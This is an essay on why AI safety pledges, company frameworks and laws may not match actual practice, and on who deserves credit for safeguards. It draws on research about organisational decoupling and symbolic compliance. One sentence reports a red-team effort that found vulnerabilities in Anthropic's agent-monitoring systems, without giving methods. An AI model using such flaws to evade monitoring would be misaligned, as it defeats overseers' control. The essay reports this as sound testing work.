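# Paper Commitments and Actual Practice: Who Deserves Credit for AI Safeguards

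## Adopted texts, working practices and the gap between them

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system, such as testing a model before release, filtering dangerous requests, or protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have issued a growing number of documents describing such safeguards, including company policies, international pledges and a few laws. A document may not change what people do at work, and sociologists have studied the gap between written policies and actual practice since the 1970s.

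Suppose a company signs a pledge to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and a year later its staff are running such tests. A civil servant reviewing the pledge, or a foundation deciding which campaign to fund next, then has to judge who deserves credit for the tests. The minister who negotiated the pledge, the campaigners who asked for it, the executive who signed it and the engineers who built the tests all have a claim. It is also possible that the engineers had been testing all along and that the pledge added nothing.

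The minister's claim starts from an adopted text, which is a law, pledge or company policy that somebody has formally passed, signed or published. The engineers' claim starts from practice, which is what an organisation's staff and systems actually do. When a safeguard works, the result of that practice is that harm does not happen or becomes less likely. Hardly anyone can point to this result, because a disaster that testing prevented leaves little evidence.

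A claim that a text changed practice needs a baseline of what the organisation was already doing. Suppose a company that pledged to test every model had tested six of the ten models it released before signing, and then tested nine of the next ten. Its follow-through, the share of the pledge it carried out, is 90%, but it tested only three more models in ten than before. A reviewer who reports only the 90% credits the pledge with six tests that the company would very likely have run anyway. Even the other three may be due more to a nervous customer or a new head of security than to the pledge. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that companies report what they did after signing, partly to show whether they acted differently than they would have without the commitment.

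### Frameworks, commitments and laws

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection, and eight set conditions for halting development.

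A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. For example, sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

A frontier AI law places duties on the developers of the most capable models. California became the first US state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety of such models when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the bill carries a civil penalty, which the state's Attorney General enforces.

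The California statute requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a developer that publishes one and then ignores it breaks the law. But developers write their own frameworks, and the wording determines how much they must do to comply. In the version that METR quotes, xAI's framework outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see what conduct would violate that sentence. Vague wording can also obscure who is supposed to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its public account of its governance because the framework described the stages of a decision without enough detail on which bodies take part. Without that detail, an outsider could not check whether the right people had made the decision.

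### Why organisations adopt what they do not carry out

The classic explanation of the gap comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. The two Stanford sociologists distinguished an organisation's formal structure, its blueprint of offices, programmes, goals and policies, from its day-to-day work. Field researchers kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings did not fit the earlier theory, which drew on Max Weber, that organisations have elaborate blueprints because blueprints coordinate complicated work. If the blueprint did not steer the work, organisations must have had another reason to keep adding to it.

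Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal programmes to gain legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Adopting these things helps an organisation attract money and trust and avoid looking negligent, even if they don't work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which an employer needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it.

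The adopted rules then conflict with the work, because they are too general for particular cases, and with one another, because they come from different sources. An organisation that inspected itself closely would only produce a public record of its own inconsistency. So managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, inspect lightly and count activity instead of outcomes (in Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured). Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments help to sustain it, because they too are more comfortable taking credentials at face value than inspecting.

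Meyer and Rowan did not regard any of this as fraud. They argued that displays of confidence commit people to making things work backstage, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly. Their paper is theoretical. It illustrates its propositions, largely with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, but does not test them. It therefore gives a reason to doubt that a text implies a practice, but no estimate of how often that doubt is justified.

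The theory may also not fit AI companies, because they sell products to customers who notice when the products fail. Meyer and Rowan expected an organization's formal structure to match its actual work closely where output is easy to judge. A model's skill at writing code is fairly easy to judge, but its contribution to the risk of a biological attack is not, so in its safety work the same company may behave more like a school than a factory.

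*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems. It found that guidelines, toolkits and policies were more widely used than before, but that training was limited, employers' support was uneven and too few tools suited daily work. This is roughly what decoupling would look like from the inside, although missing training is a more ordinary cause than the pursuit of legitimacy. The review cannot show what share of the safeguards against severe risks exist only on paper, because the studies relied mainly on interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and their subjects ranged from fairness and privacy to accessibility.

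The gap can also close with time. *Minimum Viable Ethics*, a 2024 paper on AI ethics work in technology companies, points out that the practitioners who interpret internal policy can turn a symbolic commitment into a real one. A pledge that looks empty after six months may give an employee the argument needed to get a testing team funded in the second year, and a reviewer who checked only once, early on, would miss this.

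### When staff follow the policy and the purpose fails

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to align their practices with their policies, and that researchers had overlooked what happens once they do. They distinguished two gaps. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a text but does not carry out the practice it describes, or does so only in part. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the practice as written, but it does not achieve its purpose.

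A No Smoking sign can illustrate both gaps. If people smoke underneath it, practice doesn't match policy. If everyone obeys the sign but smokes beside the building's air intake, they follow the policy without improving the air indoors, which is a means-ends gap. Bromley and Powell thought the means-ends gap was the more common and more consequential of the two in contemporary organisations. They argued that it also makes internal structures more complex, leads to endless reform and diverts resources from core goals.

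An AI developer decouples policy from practice when it promises tests and skips them, and means from ends when it runs every promised test but the tests miss what the model can do. The frameworks allow for tests that miss capabilities, since by METR's count only seven of the twelve include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation. Safeguards that are in use can also have flaws. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

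The line between policy-practice and means-ends decoupling is less clear than the definitions suggest. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of sixty articles, gives the British police as a means-ends case because the service adopted part-time working but the number of part-time posts barely rose. This could equally be called a policy half carried out, depending on whether part-time posts were the practice or the purpose. For AI safeguards, a workable rule is to count what the text instructs staff to do as practice, and what those actions were meant to achieve as the result.

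Closing the gap between rules and practice may widen the gap between practice and the rules' goals. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considers fields in which outsiders struggle to observe practices, trace causes or measure outcomes. Rule-makers in these fields write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives, so that nobody can merely pretend to comply. Such rules suit varied conditions badly, and a firm can follow them exactly and still miss the goal. The argument is conceptual. Its examples are voluntary sustainability labels for goods like timber and fish, and studies disagree about the labels' effects. Testing AI models seems similarly opaque. A fixed list of tests for every model would be easy to audit but could miss a danger found only in the newest one.

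### Four combinations of text and practice

Leaving results aside for a moment, a text and a practice can each be present or absent.

| | Practice in place | Practice absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Text adopted** | Text with practice: Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for help with biological weapons, and the company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for such help | Text without practice: developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to open their models to testing before release, and most had reportedly not done so months later |
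| **No text adopted** | Practice without text: a developer runs a programme to detect insider threats that no published policy mentions | Neither: a developer promises no testing and does none |

METR's comparison describes the Anthropic case, in which trials tested how much access to the model helped novices. The baseline of earlier practice matters most in this case because a company may write down what it already does, so credit may be harder to assign than it first appears.

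At the Bletchley summit in the UK in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, the agreed access. The magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, and the ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". By METR's count, eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework by December 2025. Statutes can also be adopted without changing practice, as happened with many employers under New York City's law on bias audits for hiring software.

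Practice without text is harder to illustrate with a named company because outsiders seldom see it. Wang and colleagues note that security concerns may keep companies from disclosing how they protect model weights or watch for insider threats. They scored companies only on public information, so a company that guarded its weights in secret would have scored the same as one that left them exposed. An observer can therefore read the documents correctly and still put a company in the wrong cell. A company may also prefer to leave a practice unwritten, since a published policy raises expectations and makes the practice awkward to drop.

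Companies that signed nothing are useful for comparison. If they take up testing as fast as companies that signed a pledge, the pledge probably did not cause the testing, unless it set a standard that the non-signers felt obliged to match.

### Causing a safeguard and meaning well

In all these cases, credit belongs to whoever caused a safeguard that would otherwise not have existed, or would have come later or worked worse. Praise for good intentions is a separate judgement, and it often goes to different people. A campaigner who spends two years securing a pledge that no company keeps may deserve admiration, but the pledge has not caused any testing. An executive who signs only to win a government contract, and then hires a testing team because the contract requires one, has helped to cause testing despite the commercial motive. Wijen sorts the motives for adopting sustainability standards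 into material interest, the wish for recognition and moral conviction. A firm with any of these motives might carry out what it adopts or neglect it.

A broken promise is likewise weak evidence of bad faith. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 nonprofit organisations around San Francisco about strategic plans, which funders often demand. Some organisations with plans believed in them fervently, and others struggled or failed to put them into practice. The paper traces such symbolic adoption to a lack of will or capacity. A small AI developer that signs a testing pledge in earnest but cannot find anyone able to run the tests has a capacity problem, though it has done no more testing than a developer that never meant to test.

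## The case for crediting whoever got the text adopted

The simplest rule gives credit for a safeguard to the people who got the law passed, the pledge signed or the company policy published. Credit depends on having caused the safeguard, so the rule is justified only if there is reason to think that adopting a text causes safeguards, or is at least the best available sign of who did. Its defenders can argue that texts are public while practice is mostly hidden, that a text gives outsiders a standard to judge practice by, that a false statement can lead to a lawsuit, and that stating a commitment can lead people to act on it.

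### Texts are public and practice is mostly hidden

A text has a date, a list of signatories and wording that anyone can check. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* names all seven and lists what the commitments left out. METR compared twelve company policies clause by clause and reported that eleven cover the security of model weights and nine set conditions for halting a release. Nobody outside the companies could make the same comparison of how well each one actually guards its weights, so a reviewer who insists on crediting practice may end up crediting whichever company talks most about it.

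A campaigner can influence whether a minister signs a pledge, but can do little about whether an engineer runs a test three years later. If funders reward only the testing, fewer people may work on getting pledges signed.

Being easy to see does not make something a cause, and even the dates can mislead. Five days after the White House published the commitments, four of the seven companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, a joint industry body for safe development. Ee and O'Brien thought this lent weight to the commitments. But five days is very little time to set up an industry body, so the four companies had probably been planning it already, and a reviewer who went by the dates would give the announcement too much credit.

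Signatures do not show who got a text adopted. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, one company piloted the first in September of that year, and the Seoul commitments followed in May 2024. METR, that company and the summit's hosts could all claim some credit for the twelve policies that now exist. A reviewer can still use the public record to decide where to start looking and whom to ask, which is far better than guessing. But the record is much stronger evidence of who promoted a text than of who caused a safeguard.

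### A standard for outsiders

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended company safety frameworks in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* ("responsible scaling policy" is an early name for such a framework). He argued that publishing one "creates a focal point for debate and for pressure to improve". The company writes down what it will do when its models reach a given level of ability, and outsiders can compare this with what it does or with what a rival has promised. The company then has to defend a particular shortfall instead of offering a general assurance that it takes safety seriously. Christiano hoped critics would identify concrete weaknesses in the policies, both to push developers and to persuade policymakers that the law should demand more.

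Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies, made a criticism of this kind in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He noted that Google DeepMind's framework, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's, did not specify which protections went with which capability level. He could be this specific only because the framework was published. Its own section on future work listed the gap as something to fix.

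A standard is less useful when almost any conduct would meet it. The companies in the White House agreement said they would release model weights "only when intended", and Ee and O'Brien found no explanation of how a company should decide when to release them. If the promise is read literally, a company could publish any model's weights and still keep it, as long as it meant to publish them. The commitments also left open how the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, should affect the decision to release the model.

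Loose standards may even do harm by reassuring people. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* objected that lobbying governments to enforce a framework like Anthropic's would make AI seem safe without making it safe. The commenter called this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. Christiano would presumably answer that critics can attack a weak public text and get it tightened, as Ee and O'Brien began to do. That seems right, but the critics are then doing much of the work and have a claim to some of the credit.

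### Liability for false statements

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. A company with no duty to publish a safety policy may therefore break the law by publishing a false one. Roughly, the regulator must show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their choices. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by forbidding large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are carrying out their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

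A company that says nothing about its testing runs much less legal risk, so whoever persuades a company to publish a statement gives regulators something to use. The statement may also have an effect well before any lawsuit, because a company lawyer who reads a draft saying "we test every model before release" has good reason to ask the engineers for proof. It is hard to know how often this happens, because such conversations are private.

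The strength of the liability argument depends on how companies word their commitments. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) takes up the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that a sentence such as "We shall be sustainable" might be a report, a promise, an expression of intention or a forecast. A false report can be deceptive, but a stated intention that later changes usually isn't, unless the speaker never held it. Companies that fear liability can therefore turn their reports into aspirations, and xAI's list of procedures that it "may utilize" carries almost no legal risk. Liability also matters only if someone with the power to sue is willing to use it. It is a good reason to credit the people behind a precise factual statement in a place where regulators act, but a poor reason to credit the people behind a vague pledge.

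### Talk that pulls practice after it

A text may also change the organisation that adopts it, even if the text is untrue when it first appears. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) made this case about corporate social responsibility (CSR), a company's efforts to do good for society and the environment, in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. They argued that a gap between a company's words and its actions can stimulate improvement, whereas most writers on the subject treated any such gap as a fault to eliminate. They call an organisation's descriptions of itself "aspirational talk" when its practices cannot yet match them.

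Their reasoning builds on Austin's theory of speech acts, which holds that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise, whatever happens next. Austin distinguished such an act from its effects on those who hear it. A company that announces a sustainability policy thereby makes a public commitment, but the later effects depend on employees, customers and critics, who may respond in ways managers did not plan. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, add that organisations often know little about a subject when they first speak about it. Their first statements are tentative and vague, and they learn what the words require by trying to live up to them.

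Some people inside companies describe the process in similar terms. In a study by Lisa Koep, summarised by Emerald Publishing, CSR professionals in the UK, Ireland and the US said that public statements prompted action inside their organisations, and one executive called such statements a "commitment device". Among AI developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic has stated that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own policy's next set of protections in time. This testimony is useful, but in both cases people are describing the value of their own organisation's commitments.

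The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson expected the opposite effect. On his account, which Christensen and colleagues discuss, organisations cannot satisfy all the demands they face, so they act on some and compensate by talking about the others. A company that has set up a council on gender equality, for example, can put off doing anything about the problem because everyone can feel that somebody is dealing with it. If Brunsson is right, a safety pledge may make testing less likely by removing the pressure to test.

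Both sides can cite the oil company BP as an example. It adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in 2001. On Brunsson's view, the slogan let BP endorse sustainability while it kept its focus on fossil fuels. Christensen and colleagues point out that the slogan also inspired parodies and increased the pressure on BP to phase those fuels out, but they don't report that this pressure changed what BP produced.

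Their main reply to Brunsson is that he looks at too short a period, since talk may drive action over several years. This is plausible. A pledge might, for example, help a testing team get funded in its second year. But the reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender of any unkept pledge can say that practice will catch up later. A reviewer who accepts the reply should ask by what date practice should have caught up.

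Whether practice follows talk may depend on how employees react. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high aspirations raised employees' moral expectations, and that employees could come to see the company as hypocritical when it failed to meet them. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that managers who keep persuading themselves with their own rhetoric create tensions that lead employees to disengage. That article and the papers by Christensen and colleagues are conceptual. They describe how talk might help or harm, but do not estimate how often it does either.

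### What followed when governments signed human rights treaties

Human rights treaties provide a larger body of evidence. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999, recording how many of six core United Nations treaties each had ratified. They scored each state's repression every year on a five-point scale covering murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment, relying mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. To measure links to civil society, they counted the international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in which each state's citizens held membership. They then estimated how ratification and memberships were related to repression, controlling for past repression, wealth, trade, democracy and population.

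On average, states that ratified more treaties treated their people somewhat worse, while states with more NGO memberships treated them better. The table gives the model's predicted chance that an otherwise average state would practise widespread repression, the middle level of the scale. "Strong links" means more memberships than three quarters of the states in the sample.

| Type of state | No treaties | All six treaties |
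|---|---|---|
| Autocracy, no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy, strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy, no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy, strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call their explanation the paradox of empty promises. The treaties had no means of punishing violators, so a government could ratify them at little risk to look respectable, which could protect it from further pressure. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But as more governments ratified, the principles in the treaties gained authority around the world. Groups such as Amnesty International supplied some of the missing enforcement by using that authority to embarrass governments that ignored the principles.

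The evidence that ratification made things worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. The study could not establish whether ratifying encouraged repression or whether governments that were already becoming more violent happened to ratify. After allowing for differences between years, the association with treaties stayed negative but was no longer statistically significant. The study also considered whether monitors looked harder at a state once it had signed. In a random sample of fifteen states, it found no systematic increase in the State Department's reporting on torture after ratification of the treaty against it.

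Other research is more favourable to the treaties. The political scientist Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, combined statistics with case studies and concluded that ratification leads to better practices on average. She gave more weight to the people with a stake in the rights than to pressure from the United Nations or other states. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, reported growing evidence that the treaties work best in stable or consolidating democracies and in countries with strong civil society activism, and that they may fail under the worst abusers. The two camps disagree about the average effect, but both give an important role to people who can use a treaty against their own government.

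Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued in their 2005 study that civil society put pressure on governments whether or not those governments had ratified the treaties. If so, the people who wrote the treaties and made them a worldwide norm may deserve a good deal of credit, while a diplomat who persuaded one more reluctant government to sign may have changed little in that country. Even crediting the treaties' writers and promoters calls for some caution, because the study counted memberships in NGOs and did not measure how those NGOs used the treaties.

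The parallel with AI pledges is also imperfect. Amnesty can interview former prisoners about how they were treated, but when a company skips a test, there is no victim to interview. Campaigners who want to use an AI pledge the way human rights groups use treaties will usually need a leak, an audit or a legal right to information.

### Texts written to become regulation

Karnofsky's argument for company policies relies less on the companies that sign them. In an if-then commitment, a developer states that certain protections must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting that help, and would have to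 store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

The conditional form is meant to let people agree on a rule while they disagree about the future. Someone who expects the capability next year gets protections soon, and someone who thinks it will never arrive gives up little beyond the cost of testing. Karnofsky suggested that more companies might then publish commitments and find out which tests and protections were practical. Auditors and standards bodies would build on the ones that worked, and after perhaps two years legislators could start to write them into law. He wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and that developers should face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. He also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival outside the system came close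 to building a more capable model.

On this theory, a text can earn credit even if its author never acts on it. Suppose a developer publishes a threshold for help with biological weapons, invokes its escape clause a year later and never tests a model. Legislators meanwhile copy the threshold into a statute, and five other developers start testing because the law requires it. The first developer's text has then helped cause testing at those five companies. It earns credit only if the legislators drew on it, the statute changed what the other companies did, and the same law would not have passed anyway.

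There is some evidence that legislators drew on the company policies. In the passages that METR quotes, California's statute requires large developers to describe how they define and assess capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Most of the company policies also have such thresholds. California acted about a year after Karnofsky's paper, sooner than he had projected. However, the statute lets developers choose their own thresholds, so it adopted the form of the commitments more than their content. The resemblance also cannot show what legislators would have written if no company had published anything.

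Voluntary commitments might have taken the place of stronger rules. Ee and O'Brien thought it was too early to tell whether the White House commitments would help or hinder regulation. Christiano said he would have significant reservations about company policies if he thought they made regulation harder, but he believed they made it easier and that the most likely alternative was less action. He based this partly on his impression of what people with more policy expertise thought, which is reasonable evidence but far from a test of the claim.

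By Karnofsky's standard, a text that nobody acts on also loses half of its value. He wanted regulation to rest on commitments that had "proven practical to implement", and a company that never runs its tests cannot show that its commitments are practical. Its text could still help people agree on which capabilities are dangerous, but legislators may give little weight to a rule that they can see the company ignoring. Readers who took the text for a promise may also reasonably feel misled, as the dispute over whether Anthropic's policy was binding suggests.

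A company can avoid some of this by separating what it promises from what it recommends. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the third version of Anthropic's policy, whose development Karnofsky led, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic cannot break a recommendation as it could a promise, but it can earn credit for one only if other developers, or the legislators who regulate them, act on it.

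## The case for crediting changed practice, or only its results

On Karnofsky's theory, a text earns credit when it leads somebody to test a model or protect its weights. A more direct rule would be to credit whoever changed what staff do, regardless of the text. Writing a policy does not find a dangerous ability in a model or stop a thief from copying the weights, so only practice can lower the risk. A few managers and lawyers can write a pledge in a month, whereas a testing team costs money every year and may delay a product. If reviewers credit both equally, companies have good reason to write the pledge and skip the testing.

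Under this rule, ministers and campaigners can earn credit as well as engineers, but only once staff have changed what they do, and only if the pledge helped cause that change. Under a stricter rule that credits only results, testing a model deserves no more credit than signing a pledge if the tests make nobody safer.

### Announcements that investors rewarded

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations gain legitimacy from programmes they do not carry out, but did not measure the gain. The management researchers Westphal and Zajac (1998) later measured it for executive pay in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*. In the 1980s investors were pressing large US companies to make their chief executives more accountable. Many companies responded with long-term incentive plans, which reward executives if the company meets profit targets over three to six years. Westphal and Zajac followed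 408 companies and counted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases, just over half, the company announced the plan to shareholders but granted no awards under it during the study.

Westphal and Zajac then compared each company's share price with the price they expected from the movements of shares in similarly risky companies. The table gives the average extra gain over the two days around the announcement.

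| | Plan carried out | Plan never carried out |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Company said the plan would serve shareholders' interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Company gave no such explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Unused plans earned about as much as those that were used, and the company's explanation made more difference than whether it paid any awards. Just over a year later, the gain was still 1.96% for the unused plans and 1.59% for the others.

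Every company that made awards announced the first of them together with its plan, so the absence of initial awards was a warning sign. Investors could see that absence in the document, but they were not necessarily careless, because they may not have known it meant the plan would stay unused. The absence of a named team, budget or starting date in a safety pledge may be a similar warning sign.

The unused plans also seem to have held back other reforms. Many investors wanted companies to stop letting chief executives chair the boards that were supposed to supervise them. In Westphal and Zajac's model, a company that had adopted an unused pay plan in the previous three years had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs. Real plans reduced the odds too, but they gave shareholders something in exchange. Brunsson expected talk to relieve the pressure to act in roughly this way. A chief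 executive powerful enough to avoid a risky pay plan might also be powerful enough to keep both jobs, although the model controlled for several measures of the board's strength.

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) found similar behaviour in share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. A buyback programme states how many shares the company may buy but not when, so a company can announce one and buy nothing. The 412 companies in the study adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. In an average year they bought only about 9% of the shares available under a programme.

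Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board, when they shared directors with companies that had left their own programmes unfinished, and when they had earlier left a pay plan unused. The last two patterns suggest that companies learned, from one another and from experience, that they could announce a programme without completing it. The study did not measure investors' reactions to the buybacks, but it cites separate work by the same two researchers that found gains for programmes companies had not carried out.

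When a company signs a safety pledge may also matter. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that companies that adopted these plans early were more likely to use them to align executives with shareholders, while later adopters may have been seeking legitimacy. If safety pledges follow the same pattern, a late signature is weaker evidence of testing than an early one, and reviewers should check later signatories more closely.

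It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI safeguards. An incentive plan puts the chief executive's own income at risk, which gives the executive an unusually personal reason not to use it. Also, 95 of the 197 plans did take effect, so a reviewer who assumed that every announced plan was real would have been right almost half the time. That is a poor basis for giving credit, but much better than no information.

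Legal duties do not necessarily prevent symbolic adoption. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights law, and Westphal and Zajac describe a case that she and her colleagues found at a small liberal arts college. An affirmative action officer there issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but kept discretion over actual hiring and promotion. Westphal and Zajac also cite Edelman's 1992 work on symbolic compliance, which found that organisations are often unwilling to carry out the plans they have adopted because doing so would mean giving up managerial control. The college is a single case, so it cannot show how common this was.

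### Faking it and muddling through

A company that breaks a promise may be deceiving people or may just be disorganised. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, tried to tell the two apart. They chose 17 multinational companies in seven industries and grouped them in twos and threes by industry and size. Each group had at least one company that carried out its social responsibility policies well and at least one that did not. The researchers held 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and trade unionists. They looked for combinations of conditions that distinguished the companies that carried out their policies well from those that did not.

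All 17 companies had published a code of ethics, mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements and reported on their social performance at least partly under an international standard. Only seven carried out their policies consistently. The researchers picked the companies for their differences, so these figures don't show how often companies in general keep such promises.

Three companies, in food, energy and mining, appeared to be faking social responsibility. Outsiders could not easily see what the companies did, and their managers saw social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. The staff responsible for it worked in communications or corporate relations. An executive at the energy company described the attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better."

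Three others, two in technology and one in chemicals, were muddling through. Outsiders disagreed about what these companies owed society, and so did their managers. Headquarters left much of the work to regional or business units, which took different approaches. A campaigner who had visited one company's factories in China said that even headquarters staff knew too little about conditions there. These explanations covered only part of the failures, and the study mostly captured a single period, so it cannot show that these circumstances caused the failures.

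Deceiving the public is worse than failing to coordinate a large company, so the difference matters a good deal for blame, but it matters less for credit. If a developer promised to test every model and tested none, its models are equally untested whether the managers were lying or each of them thought another team was running the tests.

A reviewer can still use the difference to judge what might work next. An outside audit could catch a company that is faking, but one that is muddling through may need a manager with authority over all its units, as well as time. One bank in the study adopted its policy only in 2004 and had a mediocre record when the researchers visited, but later ratings suggested it was improving.

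Texts can also understate practice, as two of the successful companies show. Sixteen of the 17 companies had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary agreement on responsible business. The exception carried out its policies well, but a reviewer who counted signatures would have ranked it last. The policy at the other, a chemicals company, deserves little credit for conduct that came before it. A manager there explained that decent treatment of employees and society had been a value for many years and that the company wrote it into policy "because we were forced to report."

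However, practice is hard to judge from outside. Crilly and colleagues asked their outside interviewees, who followed the industry closely, to rate companies, and compared the answers with those of a rating agency that had better data. In banking and food, the interviewees were consistently too generous. In mining and energy, they did not on average distinguish good performers from bad ones. A reviewer who wants to credit practice therefore needs access to internal records or staff, since a company's reputation among informed outsiders may be wrong.

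### How principles get lost before they reach a product

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who work on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviews give some idea of what goes wrong between a published principle and a finished product. Employers put products and performance measures first and gave the ethics workers little formal authority, so the workers had to rely on personal influence and charisma. Pressing for change often put them at personal risk, which could be especially acute for those from marginalised backgrounds.

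The study found gaps between policies, practices and outcomes, but also found that individuals could start changes in their companies. On the practice view, an employee who persuaded a product team to make such a change deserves more credit than the executive who published the principles. The executive may deserve a share if the employee used the principles to persuade the team.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* drew on interviews in 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Many had set up release procedures, documentation requirements and reusable tools, but the products often did not change as a result. The ethics staff had no authority over products, depended on support from senior leaders and found it hard to convey harms that had not yet happened. Their requests also clashed with launch schedules. One interviewee's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers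 but no product, and had to search the company for teams to work with. The teams that agreed were often those whose members already cared about ethics.

The interviewees made the most progress when they could present a change as preparing for regulation or improving quality. Concerns that fitted neither description were harder to advance, which is the narrowness in ethics that the paper's title refers to. This gives some support to people who campaign for laws, because the prospect of regulation gave staff an argument that a statement of principles did not.

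These findings also show that the practice view is ambiguous. A company that holds every review it promised has changed its practice, even if no review alters a product. If it promised only reviews, it has kept its word. Someone assessing safety also has to check whether any review led the company to delay, alter or cancel a release.

Product managers, who decide much of what a team works on, may have less freedom than ethics staff suppose. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers tended to see themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and some assumed that another team had dealt with the risks. One said that promotions depended on shipping products, which gave staff a reason to avoid anything that caused delay. About 47% of the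 survey respondents had acted to protect data privacy, but only 25% had audited generative AI tools and 14% had done adversarial testing or red-teaming.

The same survey provides the best evidence here for the opposing view. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry. Policies, principles and committed leaders were each associated with more of every practice in the survey. Defenders of written commitments can fairly say they would expect this pattern if policies work.

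It is also what one would expect if careful companies both write policies and test their products. Smith and colleagues relied on self-reports from a single point in time, so they could not separate these explanations. Their respondents also worked in fields as varied as retail and manufacturing, and many used models that other companies had built. Teams that test the most advanced models for severe risks may have more authority or face greater pressure to launch.

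### Running the promised test and missing the danger

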